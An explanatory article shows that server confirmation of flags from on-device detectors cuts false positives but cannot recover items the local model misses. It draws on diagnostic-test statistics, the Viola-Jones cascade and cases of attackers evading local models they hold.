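# Why server confirmation of on-device flags cuts false positives but not false negatives

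## How a local detector with server confirmation works

Some programs that detect phishing pages, malicious apps or illegal images work in two stages. A small machine-learning model on the user's phone or computer, the *local model*, checks every item. The software maker's server then checks only the items that the local model flagged, and the program warns, blocks or reports only if the server confirms the flag. This rule, called *server confirmation*, lets the server overturn false alarms, but the server can't catch harmful items that the local model missed because it never receives them. An attacker therefore only needs to evade the local model, however good the server's model is.

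Google Play Protect, the malware scanner on Android phones, follows this pattern. According to Google's *On-device protections*, Play Protect scans 200 billion apps a day, and its daily scan saves data by contacting a Google server for verification only when it has found a suspected harmful app. Proposals to search private messages and photos for illegal material tend towards the same design. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, a critical report by fourteen computer scientists and security specialists, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) expected the scale of such scanning to lead providers to add a second automated scan on the server, and perhaps a human review after that.

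### The path of one item

When a web page opens in a browser, the local model gives it a score, say between 0 and 1. A higher score means the page more closely resembles the harmful pages in the model's training data. The software compares the score with a fixed *threshold*. If the threshold is 0.8, a page that scores 0.83 gets a *flag* and a page that scores 0.79 does not.

The device then *escalates* the flagged page by sending it, or some features of it, to the server. A second model there, usually a larger one, checks it separately. The user gets a warning if this model confirms the flag and otherwise never learns of the suspicion. The process ended on the device for the page that scored 0.79. That page is a *cleared item*, and the server normally receives neither it nor its score. Engineers use the term *cascade* for a chain like this, in which each stage receives only what the previous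 one passed on.

Real systems differ in what they send. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes a detector in which a language model on the device extracts signals such as the apparent intent of the page, and Google's Safe Browsing service gives the verdict. Apple (2021) proposed a more elaborate system for photos being uploaded to iCloud, with the same basic flow but a hash comparison in place of the local model. The device would compute a perceptual hash of each photo (a short fingerprint that survives resizing or recompression) and compare it with an encrypted database of known child sexual abuse images. The result would stay hidden even from the device. Apple's server could read the matches only once an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 images, and then a second, independent hash and human reviewers would check them in turn. Apple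 never launched the system, but its documentation explains the reasoning in unusually explicit terms.

### Two errors, and which stage can correct them

A *false positive* is a harmless item that the system treats as harmful, such as a bank's real login page behind a red warning. A *false negative* is a harmful item that the system treats as harmless. Three ratios describe how often a check goes wrong and how often it has the chance to:

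- *sensitivity* = harmful items that the check catches ÷ all harmful items
- *false positive rate* = harmless items that the check wrongly flags ÷ all harmless items
- *prevalence* = harmful items ÷ all items

Sensitivity and false positive rate describe the check, while prevalence describes the traffic. Lowering the check's threshold raises both its sensitivity and its false positive rate. A false positive rate of 0.01 means that one in a hundred harmless items gets flagged, not that one flag in a hundred is wrong. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, most flags can still be wrong.

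With two stages, an item can end up in one of six ways:

| The item is | Local model | Server | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Clears it | Receives nothing | Correct |
| Harmless | Flags it | Rejects the flag | Correct: the server has undone a local error |
| Harmless | Flags it | Confirms the flag | False positive |
| Harmful | Flags it | Confirms the flag | Correct |
| Harmful | Flags it | Rejects the flag | False negative, by the server |
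| Harmful | Clears it | Receives nothing | False negative, with no later check |

The system acts only on items that the local model flagged, so the server can correct a wrong flag but can't recover a harmful item that the local model missed. The server can also add misses by rejecting correct flags. Even with a better server model, the system can't catch more harmful items than the local model flagged.

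Designers know this, and some plainly care more about false positives. Apple listed seven security and privacy requirements for its photo system. One was "extremely high confidence" that accounts would not be falsely flagged, but none set a limit on missed images. Apple matched 100 million harmless photographs against the database and got 3 wrong matches. It then assumed a far worse rate, one in a million, and chose the 30-image threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. As a result, an account with only a handful of known images would have stayed under the threshold.

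Apple said the second hash was meant to reject harmless images that someone had deliberately altered to trigger the first. Eric Rescorla, then at the browser maker Mozilla, interpreted it on his site Educated Guesswork as a way to spare human reviewers from looking at false positives. In both accounts, the second hash checks only images that have already been flagged. This focus on false positives is defensible in a system that can close an account and produce a report that may reach the police, but it leaves sensitivity entirely to the first stage.

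### Why designers choose this arrangement

Privacy is the reason vendors give most prominently. Most of what passes through a phone is harmless, so sending only flagged items to the server keeps most of a person's browsing, messages and photos on the device. Google says in *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private* that, under standard protection, Chrome sends additional data only when there is evidence of a security incident, such as a site failing a phishing check. That data may include the page's full address.

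Sending a flagged message to a server sacrifices more privacy when the chat is encrypted. Facebook Messenger checks messages from unknown accounts on the device, flags suspicious ones, and lets the user decide whether to forward one to Meta's cloud for an AI review. Malwarebytes' *Meta boosts scam protection on WhatsApp and Messenger* (2025) warned that forwarding a message probably breaks its end-to-end encryption. Apple went furthest to protect privacy, promising that it would learn nothing about any photo that did not match, but this also meant that its servers could not catch a harmful photo the device had missed.

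Checking items on the device first also cuts costs. If every device sent every item, the provider would pay for the bandwidth and for a large model to assess each one. *PhishLang* (2024) describes a phishing detector that runs entirely on the user's machine, and lists savings on server infrastructure among its advantages, along with private browsing history and less delay. Human review is even more expensive. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that messaging systems carry many billions of messages a day, so even one false positive in a thousand would leave millions of messages for central assessment. Facebook alone employed 15,000 moderators at the time. An automated second check on the server reduces the number of messages that people have to review.

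The arrangement also keeps the server's model secret. As Abelson and colleagues noted, a provider who runs a model on its own server does not have to publish it and is not limited to what a phone can compute. The provider can also compare similar content across many accounts and cut off a customer who seems to be probing the model. The *local weights*, the numbers that define the local model, remain exposed because they are stored on every user's device, where someone with enough skill can extract them.

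For phishing and scam pages, a model in the browser also has advantages in speed and viewpoint over a crawler, a program the provider could use to visit pages automatically and look for bad sites. Bawa and colleagues reported that the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, often too short a time for a crawler to find it. Some sites also show crawlers different content from what they show people, whereas a model in the browser examines the page the user received. *Know Your Phish* (2015) listed resistance to such switched content among the benefits of on-device detection, along with privacy and real-time protection. It also described a further technique that could remove false positives from the basic detector, so the idea of pairing a detector with a way to correct its false alarms is at least a decade old.

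Some recent products skip server confirmation. WhatsApp's Scam Alert, which entered a limited beta test in August 2026, classifies messages from non-contacts on the phone and shows the warning directly (Meta, 2026). No message content goes to Meta unless the user chooses to share it. Skipping confirmation is easier to justify when a flag leads to a warning the user can dismiss than when it leads to a blocked account.

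Meta collects anonymous totals, with statistical noise added, of how many warnings the model raised and what users did after seeing one. These help it estimate false positives. Neither total includes scam messages that the model cleared, so even without a server check, Meta can estimate false positives much better than false negatives.

Microsoft's Edge browser sits between local-only detection and full server confirmation. Its Scareware blocker, a local vision model that recognises full-screen scam pages, intervenes without waiting for the server. Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) introduced a sensor, switched off by default at launch, that can also notify the company's SmartScreen service without sending a screenshot. SmartScreen then tries to confirm the scam so that it can block the page for other users.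 As under full server confirmation, the server receives no report from the sensor about a scam page that the local model clears.

### Who controls the device

*Evasion* means changing a harmful item so that a detector scores it as harmless but the item still serves its purpose. How much an attacker needs evasion depends on whose device runs the detector.

A phisher controls only the content of the fake login page. The page opens in a victim's browser, on a machine that the phisher has never touched and whose owner wants the detector to work. The local model therefore runs as its makers intended, and if it flags the page, the flag goes to the server. To avoid a flag, the phisher has to change the page. He can install the same browser on his own machine, extract the local model's weights and test drafts privately before sending any links, so he can learn most of how the detector works without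 access to the victim's device.

When someone hides illegal images on their own phone, by contrast, the detector works against the device's owner. The owner may also alter the images, but often has no need to. Apple stated that its system would hash no images on devices with iCloud Photos switched off. Rescorla concluded in a later post on Educated Guesswork that the whole design assumes nobody is really trying to evade it. Abelson and colleagues added that a motivated group can move to another app if the scanner is part of a single app. An owner with more skill could also modify the scanning software so that it never reports anything.

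Abelson and colleagues drew a similar distinction between consumers who disable or avoid a scanner and distributors who alter content. One person can be both. Someone who alters illegal images before passing them on is, like the phisher, trying to get them past the scanner on any recipient's phone that still runs it, but he can also disable or avoid the scanner on his own phone, as any owner can.

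To let the server see more than flagged items, a rule could require devices to send it some of the items they cleared. This can work against a phisher because the victim's browser will follow the rule. It won't stop a phone owner who has already disabled the scanner, since the rule relies on the same software.

### A service with 10 million items a day

A hypothetical service handles 10 million items a day, of which 1,000 are harmful and 9,999,000 harmless, a prevalence of 0.0001. The local model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and the server's model has a sensitivity of 0.95. Both have a false positive rate of 0.01. The service acts on an item only if both models flag it. The example assumes that the server's two rates are the same for escalated items as for items in general. This may not hold in practice, because items that one model misclassifies may well be the sort that another misclassifies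 too.

The figures are round numbers, not measurements of any product, and the false positive rates are on the high side. *Know Your Phish* reports that the best large-scale phishing detectors of 2015 wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of legitimate pages, a tenth of the rate assumed here. Apple's rate of 3 wrong matches in 100 million photos is several orders of magnitude lower, but its task was easier because it only had to recognise copies of known images, while a phishing or malware model has to judge items not yet catalogued.

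## What probability theory says about two checks in a row

The effect of server confirmation on both kinds of error comes down to multiplying fractions.

### Why the local model sets a ceiling

Let s1 be the local model's sensitivity, and let s2 be the share of the harmful items *it has already flagged* that the server confirms. The system then catches a fraction s2 of a fraction s1:

combined sensitivity = s1 × s2

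Since s2 is a share, it can't be greater than 1, so the product can't be greater than s1, however good the server's model is.

Harmless items follow the same rule. If the local model wrongly flags a share f1 of them and the server wrongly confirms a share f2 of those flags, then

combined false positive rate = f1 × f2

Server confirmation multiplies both the false alarm rate and the catch rate by a number below 1. This reduces false positives, but the system also catches fewer real cases, so false negatives can only increase.

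Both formulas hold exactly, however the two models are related, because s2 and f2 describe the server's performance on flagged pages only. Rates measured on a general mix of pages give the right product only if the server performs equally well on flagged pages.

Doctors use the same rule when they order a second test only for patients who tested positive on the first. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call it the AND rule, or "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to rule out the disease. They point out that a patient with a false negative on the first test never gets the second, so the sequence can perform badly even if the second test is very sensitive.

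### The worked example

In the hypothetical service, the local model flags 900 of the day's 1,000 harmful items and 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. These 100,890 items, about 1% of the traffic, go to the server. If the server's general confirmation rates of 0.95 for harmful items and 0.01 for harmless ones also hold for flagged items, it confirms 855 of the harmful items and about 1,000 of the harmless ones.

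| | Local model alone | With server confirmation | With a perfect server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 900 | 855 | 900 |
| Harmful items missed | 100 | 145 | 100 |
| False positives | 99,990 | about 1,000 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.9% | about 46% | 100% |

*Precision* is the share of items acted on that are harmful. If the local model acted alone, fewer than one warning in a hundred would be justified, and users would soon learn to ignore them. With server confirmation, nearly half are justified. Confirmation cuts false positives by 99% but increases misses by 45%.

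False positives fall because both models must wrongly flag the same item. The server doesn't need a lower false positive rate for this to work. Both models have the same rate here, so the server would also wrongly flag 99,990 items if it checked all 10 million by itself.

The local model misses 100 of the 145 items and the server misses 45, so a perfect server would remove only those 45 misses. Halving the server's misses on flagged items, by raising s2 from 0.95 to 0.975, would catch about 22 more harmful items a day, while halving the local model's misses, by raising s1 from 0.90 to 0.95, would catch about 47 more. An operator who judged the system by its precision or by complaints about wrong warnings would have little reason to notice this, because neither measure includes the 100 items that never reached the server.

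### When the two models err on the same items

The figures of 855 and 1,000 assume *conditional independence*, which means that a local flag doesn't change the server's chance of confirming, either among harmful items or among harmless ones. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2025) explains that medical researchers commonly make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics, and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their test's results depend on the results of other tests.

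Two phishing detectors may not make their mistakes independently. A small bank's real login page, with an unfamiliar address and a layout borrowed from a larger bank, may look suspicious to any model trained on examples of phishing. If so, the server will wrongly confirm more than 1% of the local model's wrong flags.

Statisticians correct for this by adding a covariance, a term that measures how far two results tend to coincide. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* (2017), which evaluates tests for an intestinal infection in sheep, gives the formulas. In the terms used here they become:

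- combined sensitivity = (local sensitivity × server sensitivity) + covariance among harmful items
- combined false positive rate = (local rate × server rate) + covariance among harmless items

The rates on the right are now each model's rates on items in general. The covariance is zero if the models are independent and positive if they tend to give the same verdict. It is easier to read as a correlation, where 0 means independence and 1 means the verdicts always match. The next table applies the same correlation to harmful and harmless items in the example.

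| Correlation | False positives | Reduction from 99,990 | Harmful items missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99% | 145 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 10,900 | 89% | 138 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 25,700 | 74% | 129 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 50,500 | 49% | 112 | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the false positives by eleven. If the two models' errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only one harmless item in 10,000. Among almost 10 million harmless items, a slight tendency to agree adds far more false positives than that. The number of misses changes much less, falling slightly as the server confirms more of the local model's correct flags, but it can't fall below 100.

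The possible range for each error shows the same contrast. The local model misses 100 harmful items, and the server's model would miss 50 if it checked everything. The system misses 100 items if those 50 are all among the 100, and 150 if the two groups don't overlap. The false positives could range from zero, if the models never wrongly flag the same item, to 99,990, if they always do.

Fanshawe and colleagues analysed patients in Oxford who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, and their data show how large this effect can be. The first test wrongly flagged 129 of 1,299 patients without cancer, and the second wrongly flagged 111. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had two false positives, but the published counts show 63. Requiring two positive results would therefore have cut false positives by about half, compared with about nine-tenths if the errors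 had been independent.

This is a harsh comparison, since repeating one test should produce more shared errors than using two different ones. Still, shared errors generally make a second check less useful. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot* (2019), which compares tests for glanders, a disease of horses, also notes that positive covariance shrinks the benefit of requiring two positive results. A designer can try to reduce the overlap by giving the server's model different evidence, such as the age of a web address or its links to known attackers. A server model that receives only features computed by the local model has less scope to produce a different result.

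The system acts only on items that the local model flagged. Its sensitivity therefore cannot exceed the local model's, and confirmation cannot add false positives, whether or not the two checks are independent. The 99% reduction and the 46% precision do assume independence, so an operator would have to measure them on real flags. This is possible because the server receives every flagged item.

### Acting when either check is positive

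The opposite rule acts if either check is positive. Fanshawe and colleagues call it the OR rule, or "believe the positive". A harmful item now escapes only if both models miss it, so with independent errors

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − local sensitivity) × (1 − server sensitivity)

In the example, the share of harmful items caught is 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995, so 5 harmful items get through. But a harmless item now avoids a warning only if neither model flags it, so the false positive rate nearly doubles to 0.0199. The service would produce about 199,000 false positives a day, and its precision would drop to 0.5%.

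Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, compared the two rules for COVID-19 in a simulation. They assumed a rapid test with 70% sensitivity and a 3% false positive rate, and a slower, more accurate laboratory PCR test with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate. They also assumed that the two tests' errors were independent. In one scenario, meant to resemble border screening, 50 of 100,000 people carried the virus.

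| Strategy | Infected people found | Infected people missed | False positives | PCR tests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test alone | 35 | 15 | 2,999 | 0 |
| PCR alone | 45 | 5 | 1,999 | 100,000 |
| PCR only after a positive rapid test | 32 | 18 | 60 | 3,034 |
| PCR only after a negative rapid test | 48 | 2 | 4,938 | about 97,000 |

The third strategy has the same structure as server confirmation. It cuts false positives by 98% and needs only 3% of the PCR tests, but it misses three more infected people than the rapid test alone. Using the PCR test only for confirmation misses 18 of the 50 infected people, while giving it to everyone would miss only 5.

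Pokharel and colleagues also modelled a hospital where 20% of patients were infected. Confirmation left 7,400 of 20,000 infected people undiagnosed, compared with 6,000 for the rapid test alone. They warned that these missed diagnoses could affect the spread of the disease. Sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both scenarios, so the number of missed people is much larger here only because prevalence is higher.

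They also noted that reversing the order of the tests would leave the errors unchanged. Under the AND rule, the system can be no more sensitive than its less sensitive test, whichever runs first. For an on-device detector, however, the order affects what data the operator has. If the server checked every item first, the operator would have its verdict on all of them and could later switch to the OR rule or weight the two scores differently. When the local model runs first, the server doesn't check items that the local model clears, so the operator would need to collect more data to make either change.

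Medical programmes usually try to limit missed cases by choosing a sensitive first test. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (2020), on tests for neglected tropical diseases, describes the typical arrangement, in which everyone takes a highly sensitive test and those who test positive then take a highly specific one, which gives few false positives. The second test can be expensive because few people need it. In the hypothetical service, the less sensitive model comes first because it is the one that fits on a phone.

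The OR rule is appealing where a miss is the worse error. Fanshawe and colleagues considered it the likelier choice for suspected bowel cancer, because the AND rule can't raise sensitivity above that of a single test. But dependence between tests can shrink the OR rule's benefit too. In their data, one stool test caught 9 of the 10 cancers, so two independent tests under the OR rule would be expected to catch 99%. The two tests caught 90%, because both missed the same patient. With only ten cancers, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from about 60% to 98%.

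Even if the two models' errors overlapped as much as possible, the server in the example would catch 50 of the 100 harmful items that the local model cleared, provided it received every item. Its model would catch 950 of the 1,000 harmful items, and the local model flagged only 900. With independent errors, the server would catch 95 of the 100. But to apply the OR rule, the server would have to receive all 9.9 million cleared items, about 98 times as many as it receives under confirmation, which would remove the privacy and cost reasons for having a local model.

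### A cascade designed around its first stage

Some engineers have used the AND rule with far more than two checks and still missed few of the items they wanted. Viola and Jones's *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001) presented a face detector that ran at 15 frames a second on an ordinary desktop computer. The detector tested small windows at every position and scale in each image. According to their *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, a typical image has about 50,000 such windows, of which at most a few dozen contain a face.

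Viola and Jones built a cascade of 38 classifiers, beginning with very simple ones, because running a large classifier on every window would have been too slow. If any stage rejects a window, the program discards it at once, and only a window that passes all 38 stages counts as a face. Most windows fail so early that the program runs fewer than two stages per window on average.

In a later journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), they explained the design with a simpler cascade of ten stages. Each stage passes 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces that reach it, so for the whole cascade

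- detection rate = 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times ≈ 0.90
- false positive rate = 0.30 multiplied by itself ten times ≈ 0.000006

Ten filters that each let through almost a third of the non-faces together let through about 6 in a million, and they miss one face in ten. As with s2 and f2, each rate refers only to the windows that reach that stage, so multiplying the rates doesn't require the stages to be independent.

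Each stage can easily limit the non-faces it passes to 30%, but passing 99% of faces is hard. If each stage passed 90% of faces instead, the same cascade would find only 35% of them.

In the formula, a miss lowers the detection rate by the same amount at any stage. Early stages matter more in practice because they are the crudest, and every face has to pass them before a better classifier can examine it. If the first of the ten stages passed only 90% of faces, the cascade would find 82% of all faces, and no more than 90% even if the other nine stages were perfect.

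An early stage that is too lenient does much less harm than one that is too strict. If the first stage passed 60% of non-faces instead of 30%, the final false positive rate would double to about 12 in a million. Adding one more stage of the same quality would reduce it to less than 4 in a million, but would also discard another 1% of faces. Later stages cannot recover a face that the first one discarded.

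Viola and Jones called the false negative rate the key measure of such a filter. For the first stage of their face detector, they took a classifier that used only two image features and lowered its threshold until it passed every face in a validation set. At that threshold, it also passed 40% of the non-faces. In their asymmetric AdaBoost paper, they changed the training method to penalize missed faces more than false alarms, because standard AdaBoost treats the two errors equally.

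By these standards, the local model in the example has its error rates reversed. It wrongly flags only 1% of harmless items but misses 10% of harmful ones. A first stage as lenient as Viola and Jones's would escalate about 4 million harmless items a day instead of 100,000. Their second stage ran on the same computer as the first, so passing on a non-face took only a little processing time. Sending a harmless web page or private photo to a server uses bandwidth and exposes something about the user, so the operator has a reason to keep the threshold high even though a lower one would miss fewer harmful items.

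Viola and Jones also addressed shared errors by training each stage on the non-faces that all the earlier stages had wrongly accepted. These were harder than typical non-faces, so later stages had higher false positive rates at a given detection rate, but each stage specialised in the mistakes that remained. The operator of an on-device detector can likewise train the server's model on the local model's wrong flags, which should lower f2. Training it on the local model's misses would not help if the server only confirms flags, because similar harmful items would still never reach it.

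### What to send when communication is limited

Escalating only the suspicious items can still be a good use of a small budget, as research on sensor networks shows. In distributed detection, several sensors report to a central computer, the fusion centre, which decides whether a target such as an aircraft is present. Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom (1993), in *A Low Communication Rate Scheme for Distributed Detection*, observed that most of the small regions such a system monitors are obviously empty. Constant "no" reports from the sensors waste bandwidth and the fusion centre's processing time. They proposed that each sensor should either send its observation or send nothing.

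The same engineers worked out when a sensor should send in *Censoring sensors* (1996). Their rule uses the *likelihood ratio* of an observation:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if a target is present ÷ probability of the observation if no target is present

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way. A ratio of 50 is strong evidence for a target, and 0.02 is equally strong evidence against one. Rago and colleagues proved that, if the sensors' data are conditionally independent and the communication rate is limited, a sensor should transmit only when its ratio lies outside a single interval. Observations inside the interval are the least worth sending. When a sensor sends nothing, the fusion centre can still infer that its ratio was in that interval.

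In the general form of the rule, a sensor may also have to send strong evidence that no target is present. With server confirmation, a device sends nothing about a page that looks very safe. This makes sense when harmful items are rare. The system already treats an item as harmless by default, so a report that a page looks safe would use bandwidth without changing what the system does.

In the example, about 1 in 112 flagged items is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 items overall and about 1 in 99,000 cleared items. Suppose the server can check only 100,890 items a day. It catches 855 harmful items if it checks the flagged ones, about 10 if it checks a random sample of all traffic, and about one if it checks only cleared items. Escalating the flagged items is therefore the best of the three options for an operator who wants to catch as many harmful items as possible today.

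Two assumptions behind the theorem fit on-device detection poorly. The first is conditional independence. A fusion centre can combine reports from several sensors, so other sensors may catch what one misses. But browsers that run the same local model will tend to miss the same phishing pages, so even a thousand users add almost no protection against a page the model gets wrong.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities in the likelihood ratio are known and fixed. *Robust and locally-optimum decentralized detection with censoring sensors* (2002) extended the approach to signals and noise whose distributions the designer knows only imperfectly. An opponent who studies the rule is a harder problem. The figure of 1 in 99,000 applies only when the makers of harmful pages don't respond to the detector, so it no longer holds once they start testing their pages against the local model before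 publishing them.

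## What changes when the attacker holds the local weights

In the worked example, the local model misses 10% of harmful items by accident. An attacker who holds the local weights can test an item on the model in advance and keep changing it until the model misses it.

### The argument step by step

1. An attacker can extract the local weights and run the local model on his own machine.
2. Drafts that he tests there never reach the server, whatever the verdict.
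3. He releases only a draft that his copy of the model clears.
4. The model on a victim's device gives the released item the same verdict as his copy did.
5. The server receives only items that the local model on a user's device has flagged.

It follows that the server receives neither the finished item nor the failed drafts, so improving its model makes no difference to this attacker.

Holding the weights helps an attacker mainly by letting him test in private. If a phisher tests his drafts in an ordinary browser that uses server confirmation, the browser escalates every draft it flags, so the server receives his failures, perhaps as a run of near-identical pages from one machine. If he runs the extracted model separately, the server receives nothing.

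The attacker's weakest assumption is that his copy of the model will give the same result as the victim's. The provider may have updated the model since he got his copy, or the page may look different on a phone. Abelson and colleagues recommended varying detection algorithms between users where possible, so that a failure in one doesn't affect everyone. An attacker would then have to test against every version he could obtain and guess about the rest. When devices run copies of the same model, an attacker can check an attack once and then use it against many of them, according to MITRE's *Verify Attack*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems.

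### Private tests and tests that leave traces

Malware authors have worked like this for years. According to a Microsoft post about its Defender antivirus software, attackers usually build a new version of their malware, test it offline against antivirus products, and adjust it until it passes. They start the campaign only after that, and the antivirus companies have to catch up. When the models run in Microsoft's cloud, attackers must either skip the testing or do it where the company can watch.

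*Protecting the Protector* (Parikh, Stewart and Treit, 2018), a talk by Microsoft staff at the Black Hat security conference, made the same comparison. It listed offline protection as the advantage of a model on the user's machine and "silent adversarial brute force attacks" as its drawback. The slides also describe an attack that did leave traces. The attackers guessed some of the main features that Microsoft's models relied on, then generated synthetic traffic to quickly build a good reputation for a digital certificate. The team first noticed an unusually large share of traffic that the models could not classify. While investigating it, they found other, smaller attacks, then built additional models to filter the fake traffic out of their data. If the attackers had been testing against a model on their own computers, the team would have had no odd traffic to investigate.

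Criminals could also buy private testing as a service. AVCheck was a website where customers could scan a file with many antivirus products without alerting the products' makers, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. On 27 May 2025, US authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized AVCheck and related sites that disguised malware, as The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reported.

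### How many harmful items the system still catches

Let *a* be the share of harmful items that attackers have tested and altered so that they pass the local model. The system catches none of these. If it catches the rest at the old rates, then

final sensitivity = (1 − a) × s1 × s2

where s1 and s2 have the same meanings as before but now describe only items that nobody has adapted. For the hypothetical service with 1,000 harmful items a day, this gives:

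| Share that evades (a) | Harmful items caught | Caught with a perfect server | Precision with the ordinary server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 855 | 900 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 641 | 675 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 428 | 450 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 86 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When half the harmful items evade the local model (*a* = 0.5), a perfect server would add only about 22 catches a day. Reducing *a* to 0.4 would add about 86. When *a* is 1, no harmful items reach the server, so improving it adds no catches.

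The server's model might well recognise many of the evading items if it received them. It would catch 475 of the 500 if the changes that fooled the local model had no effect on it. The real figure would probably be lower, because an image alteration that confuses one perceptual hashing algorithm is likely to confuse many others, as Abelson and colleagues point out. But under server confirmation, the server receives only the items that the local model flags, so its ability to recognise these 500 makes no difference.

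An operator would also struggle to notice the change. Nearly all items that reach the server are harmless ones the local model flagged wrongly, so even at *a* = 1 the number of escalated items falls by less than 1%. Confirmed flags drop by about 23% at *a* = 0.5, but they would drop by the same amount if half the attackers had given up.

### Attackers who control the device

A phone owner who disables the scanner, or blocks its messages to the server, needs neither the weights nor any testing.

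In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) expected offenders who exchange abuse images with each other to tamper with their apps. Both were senior technical officials at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its National Cyber Security Centre, and they broadly favoured scanning on the device. They thought tampering was not an issue when an offender approaches a child, because the child is highly unlikely to be using a modified app. For those cases, they suggested a language model on the child's phone that would detect a conversation heading towards grooming, warn the child, and encourage them to report it to human moderators.

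Their reply addresses tampering but not private testing. The offender can test his messages on his own copy of the model. This would be harder for him than for a phisher, though, because the other person writes half of the conversation, and he can't test that half in advance.

Both kinds of attacker increase *a*, but the remedies differ. Retraining the local model may help it flag the phisher's next page, but won't help on a phone whose owner has stopped the model from running.

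### Objections to the argument

Holding the local weights lets an attacker test ways to evade the model without the defender seeing the failed attempts. An attacker without the weights may do nearly as well by sending queries to a server. Abelson and colleagues cite work by Hao and others, who altered images to evade perceptual hashing on a server, with no access to the scanner and only a limited number of queries. AVCheck's customers did not need to extract any weights either. But server queries reach the defender, and a provider that notices them can block the account or train its model on the failed attempts. The provider may miss them, since Microsoft's service was handling about 2.3 billion queries a day in 2018, according to Parikh and colleagues, and MITRE warns that an attacker may need very few queries to verify that an attack works. Keeping the model on a server therefore makes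 evasion riskier and harder, but doesn't prevent it.

Changing an item to evade detection can also make it less useful to the attacker. A fake bank page that no longer looks like the bank's may get past the detector, but it won't deceive many customers. Microsoft used a similar idea in its *monotonic* models. An ordinary malware classifier weighs suspicious features against reassuring ones, so attackers add reassuring ones, such as a digital signature from a trusted authority. A monotonic model counts only suspicious features. Adding something to the file can never lower its score, so the attacker has to remove something suspicious, which may be a part that the malware needs. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of these models blocked malware that its other models would have missed.

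That is good evidence that a designer can make evasion harder, but the monotonic models caught less malware overall, and Microsoft ran them in the cloud alongside its ordinary classifiers. A provider that copied the approach on the device would also want to run both kinds of model and escalate an item if either flagged it. A program's features are also much easier to sort into suspicious and reassuring ones than a photo's pixels are. For images, Abelson and colleagues cite experiments in which nearly imperceptible changes avoided detection, so the altered image was as useful to its owner as the original.

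Updates to the local model can stop an evasion from working. Suppose the provider issues an update every week, each update defeats every existing evasion, and attackers need a day to find a new one. If they keep releasing items all week, a seventh of those items will not have been tested against the current model. In the example with *a* = 0.5, the evading share falls to about 0.43 and the system catches 489 harmful items a day instead of 428. But attackers can learn from private tests that the old evasion has stopped working, and wait a day until they have a new one. Everything they release then passes again, so the update has only delayed them by a day.

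How much that matters depends on how long the item has to last. The average malicious site lasts only minutes, so most are gone before any update arrives. An image that circulates for years will still be around after many model updates, and a later version may flag it if the software scans it again. Abelson and colleagues suggested that contested material might require daily updates, as email spam does. They also noted that many Android manufacturers stop patching phones after they stop selling them. If the model arrives only with system updates, an old evasion will keep working on those phones. The provider also has to learn of an evasion before it can train a model against it, and the server receives no examples.

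The best-supported objection is that few offenders bother to adapt. According to Levy and Robinson, people who share abuse images in disgust or as a misguided joke seem to account for many of the 29.4 million reports that the main US clearinghouse received in 2021. Such people have no reason to test an image against a detector first. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues more generally that many threats of this kind don't warrant a hardened model, because an attack is unlikely or a measure outside the model works better, though it also identifies cases where a hardened model is necessary. If *a* is only 0.05, the service in the example still catches 812 of 1,000 harmful items, which many operators would accept.

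However, reports are a poor guide to how many people adapt, because an image that gets past every scanner doesn't produce an automatic report. Also, *a* is a share of items, not people. If 5 out of 100 phishers produce half of all phishing pages, *a* reaches 0.5 when only those 5 adapt.

Adapting also takes little skill when someone else sells the means to do it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports in *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* that Dutch police described AVCheck as one of the services of its kind that criminals used most. Customers used another service to disguise their malware, tested it on AVCheck or a similar site, and deployed it only once it was undetectable. It seems reasonable to expect a low *a* for images that people share on impulse and a much higher one for commercial malware and phishing, where an undetected item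 earns money.

### What theory says about cascades under attack

Theorists have mostly studied the related question of whether a chain of robust models is itself robust. A *certified* classifier gives each input a label and, when it can, a proof that no change below a fixed size would alter that label. One model can certify only some inputs, so researchers have combined several in a cascade. The cascade returns the first certified label, or the last model's label if none is certified.

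*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade's certificate can be wrong even when every certificate from its individual models is right. Suppose a cascade has two models, A and B. A can't certify its answer for some image, so the cascade moves on to B, which certifies "cat". For a slightly different image, A certifies "dog", and the cascade stops there. Both models' certificates are correct, because A gave none for the first image and B would still label the second one "cat". But the cascade's certificate for "cat" is wrong, because a small change to the image changed the cascade's answer to "dog".

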